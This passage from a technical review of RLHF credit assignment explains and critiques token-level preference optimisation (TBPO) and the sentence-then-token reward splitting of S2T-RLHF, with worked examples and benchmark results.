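*S* scores a token given its own prefix. The score is either the expected reward after choosing that token or the gain in expected reward over the average choice.

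The two tokens follow different prefixes, so a comparison of their scores also reflects how good the earlier text was. TBPO corrects for this with a weight that depends only on the two prefixes. One version, TBPO-Q, learns the correction with a small extra network, while TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergence at each prefix. TBPO then fits the model to the token preferences using a family of loss functions called Bregman divergences, which includes DPO's loss as a special case.

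Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough model, this loss leads to the best policy for a token-level objective, which values each token as if the reference model will write the rest of the response. Mudgal and colleagues use the same kind of objective for Controlled Decoding. This objective doesn't lead to π\* in general, so a "token-wise optimal" policy isn't necessarily optimal for the response-level objective.

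The preference model is also hard to reconcile with how people choose. It calculates the probability that one response beats another by multiplying the probabilities that it wins at each position. If the preferred response has a 60% chance of winning at each of two positions, it wins both 36% of the time and loses both 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% of cases, each response wins one position and the model counts neither as the winner, although annotators still choose one.

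Another drawback of pairing tokens by position is that the loss stops at the end of the shorter response. The courteous reply has 22 tokens and the curt one has 10. TBPO compares "I" with "Late", "am" with "parcels" and so on, but leaves the last 12 tokens of the courteous reply out of the loss: "our depot this morning. It should reach you by Thursday."

Despite this, TBPO did well in tests. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics:

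| Method | Unit of preference | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | Response | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | Response | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TDPO | Response, with token KL terms | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TBPO-Q | Token | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | Token | 60.7 | 70.5 |

BPO is the most informative baseline for TBPO because it applies the same type of loss to whole responses. TBPO beat it by more than 2 points with Mistral and nearly 5 with Llama. TDPO scored below DPO on one model and above it on the other.

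These benchmarks measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether people like its answers. On 200 HH-RLHF prompts, two language-model judges also favoured TBPO, whose answers were shorter than the other methods'. On MT-Bench, TBPO tied with TDPO in many comparisons and won most of the rest. This is decent evidence that token-level training can work well even when its underlying assumption about preferences is doubtful.

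### Dividing the reward twice

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that rewards should be assigned at more than one granularity. Sentences carry the main meaning of a response, but within a sentence a name or a "not" can matter far more than the other words. Their method first divides a response's reward among its grammatical sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It uses an ordinary response-level reward model without retraining it.

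To find the sentence shares, the method replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change. From these changes it estimates an influence vector for each sentence, which shows the direction in meaning that affects the reward. A procedure based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, turns the vectors into positive utilities *u*<sub>i</sub>. Sentence *i* then receives

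$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y)$$

When the influence vectors are at right angles, *u*<sub>i</sub> is the length of sentence *i*'s vector. If the courteous reply has a reward of 0.6 and its sentences' vectors have lengths 1, 2 and 1, the sentences receive 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15.

A small network then assigns a positive weight to each token, and the weights in each sentence add up to one. The network learns along with the model during reinforcement learning. The method uses the weights to increase or decrease, within fixed limits, the credit that PPO has calculated for the response.

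Since all the shares are positive, every sentence gets a reward with the same sign as the whole response's reward. In the example, the guess about the depot receives the largest positive share, whereas a sentence reward model could have given it −0.7. An influence vector also has the same length whether replacing the sentence raises the reward or lowers it by the same amount. S2T-RLHF can therefore identify which sentences matter, but it can't single out a bad sentence in a good response.

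Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH-RLHF and compared the full method with versions that used only one of the two steps. The remaining comparisons were ties:

| S2T-RLHF against | Win / loss, GPT-4o-mini | Win / loss, 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Response reward only | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Sentence step only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token step only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |

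The combination beat each step alone according to both judges, which supports the claim that two levels are better than one, at least within this method. The judges' results differ on which step contributes more. According to GPT-4o-mini, the full method's lead over the sentence step alone was as large as its lead over an ordinary response reward. That would mean the sentence step adds little by itself, which would weaken the argument that sentences are the natural unit. According to the reward model, however, the sentence step came closest to the full method.

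Chen and colleagues also claim that sentence shares make training more stable. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average jump in PPO's objective between measurements was 0.0113 with response rewards, 0.0062 with the token step, 0.0013 with the sentence step and 0.0010 with both. Late in training the gap was much smaller, with averages of 0.0111 for response rewards and 0.0072 for both steps. With three random seeds, the reported spreads are larger than most of these differences. A more practical concern is that token rewards sometimes made training collapse in tests with higher learning rates.

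The full method also moved further from the original model than response rewards did. Its KL divergence late in training was 0.0084, compared with 0.0052 for response rewards, 0.0062 for the sentence step and 0.0090 for the token step. Some of its higher reward may therefore come from stronger optimisation rather than better credit assignment.

Replacing sentences adds computation to training. A response with ten sentences and four alternatives for each would need 40 extra reward-model evaluations, and the alternatives also have to be generated. The sentence and segment reward models avoid both steps because they score every boundary in one pass over the finished response. Chen and colleagues also compared S2T-RLHF with two methods that divide a response reward among tokens. S2T-RLHF beat both methods under both judges, but it led one of the methods, SCAR, by only 48.1% to 43.1% with GPT-4o-mini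 and 45.8% to 44.1% with the reward model. They didn't compare it with a reward model trained to score sentences or segments, so the results don't show whether dividing the reward twice is better than learning a reward that can be negative for a bad sentence.
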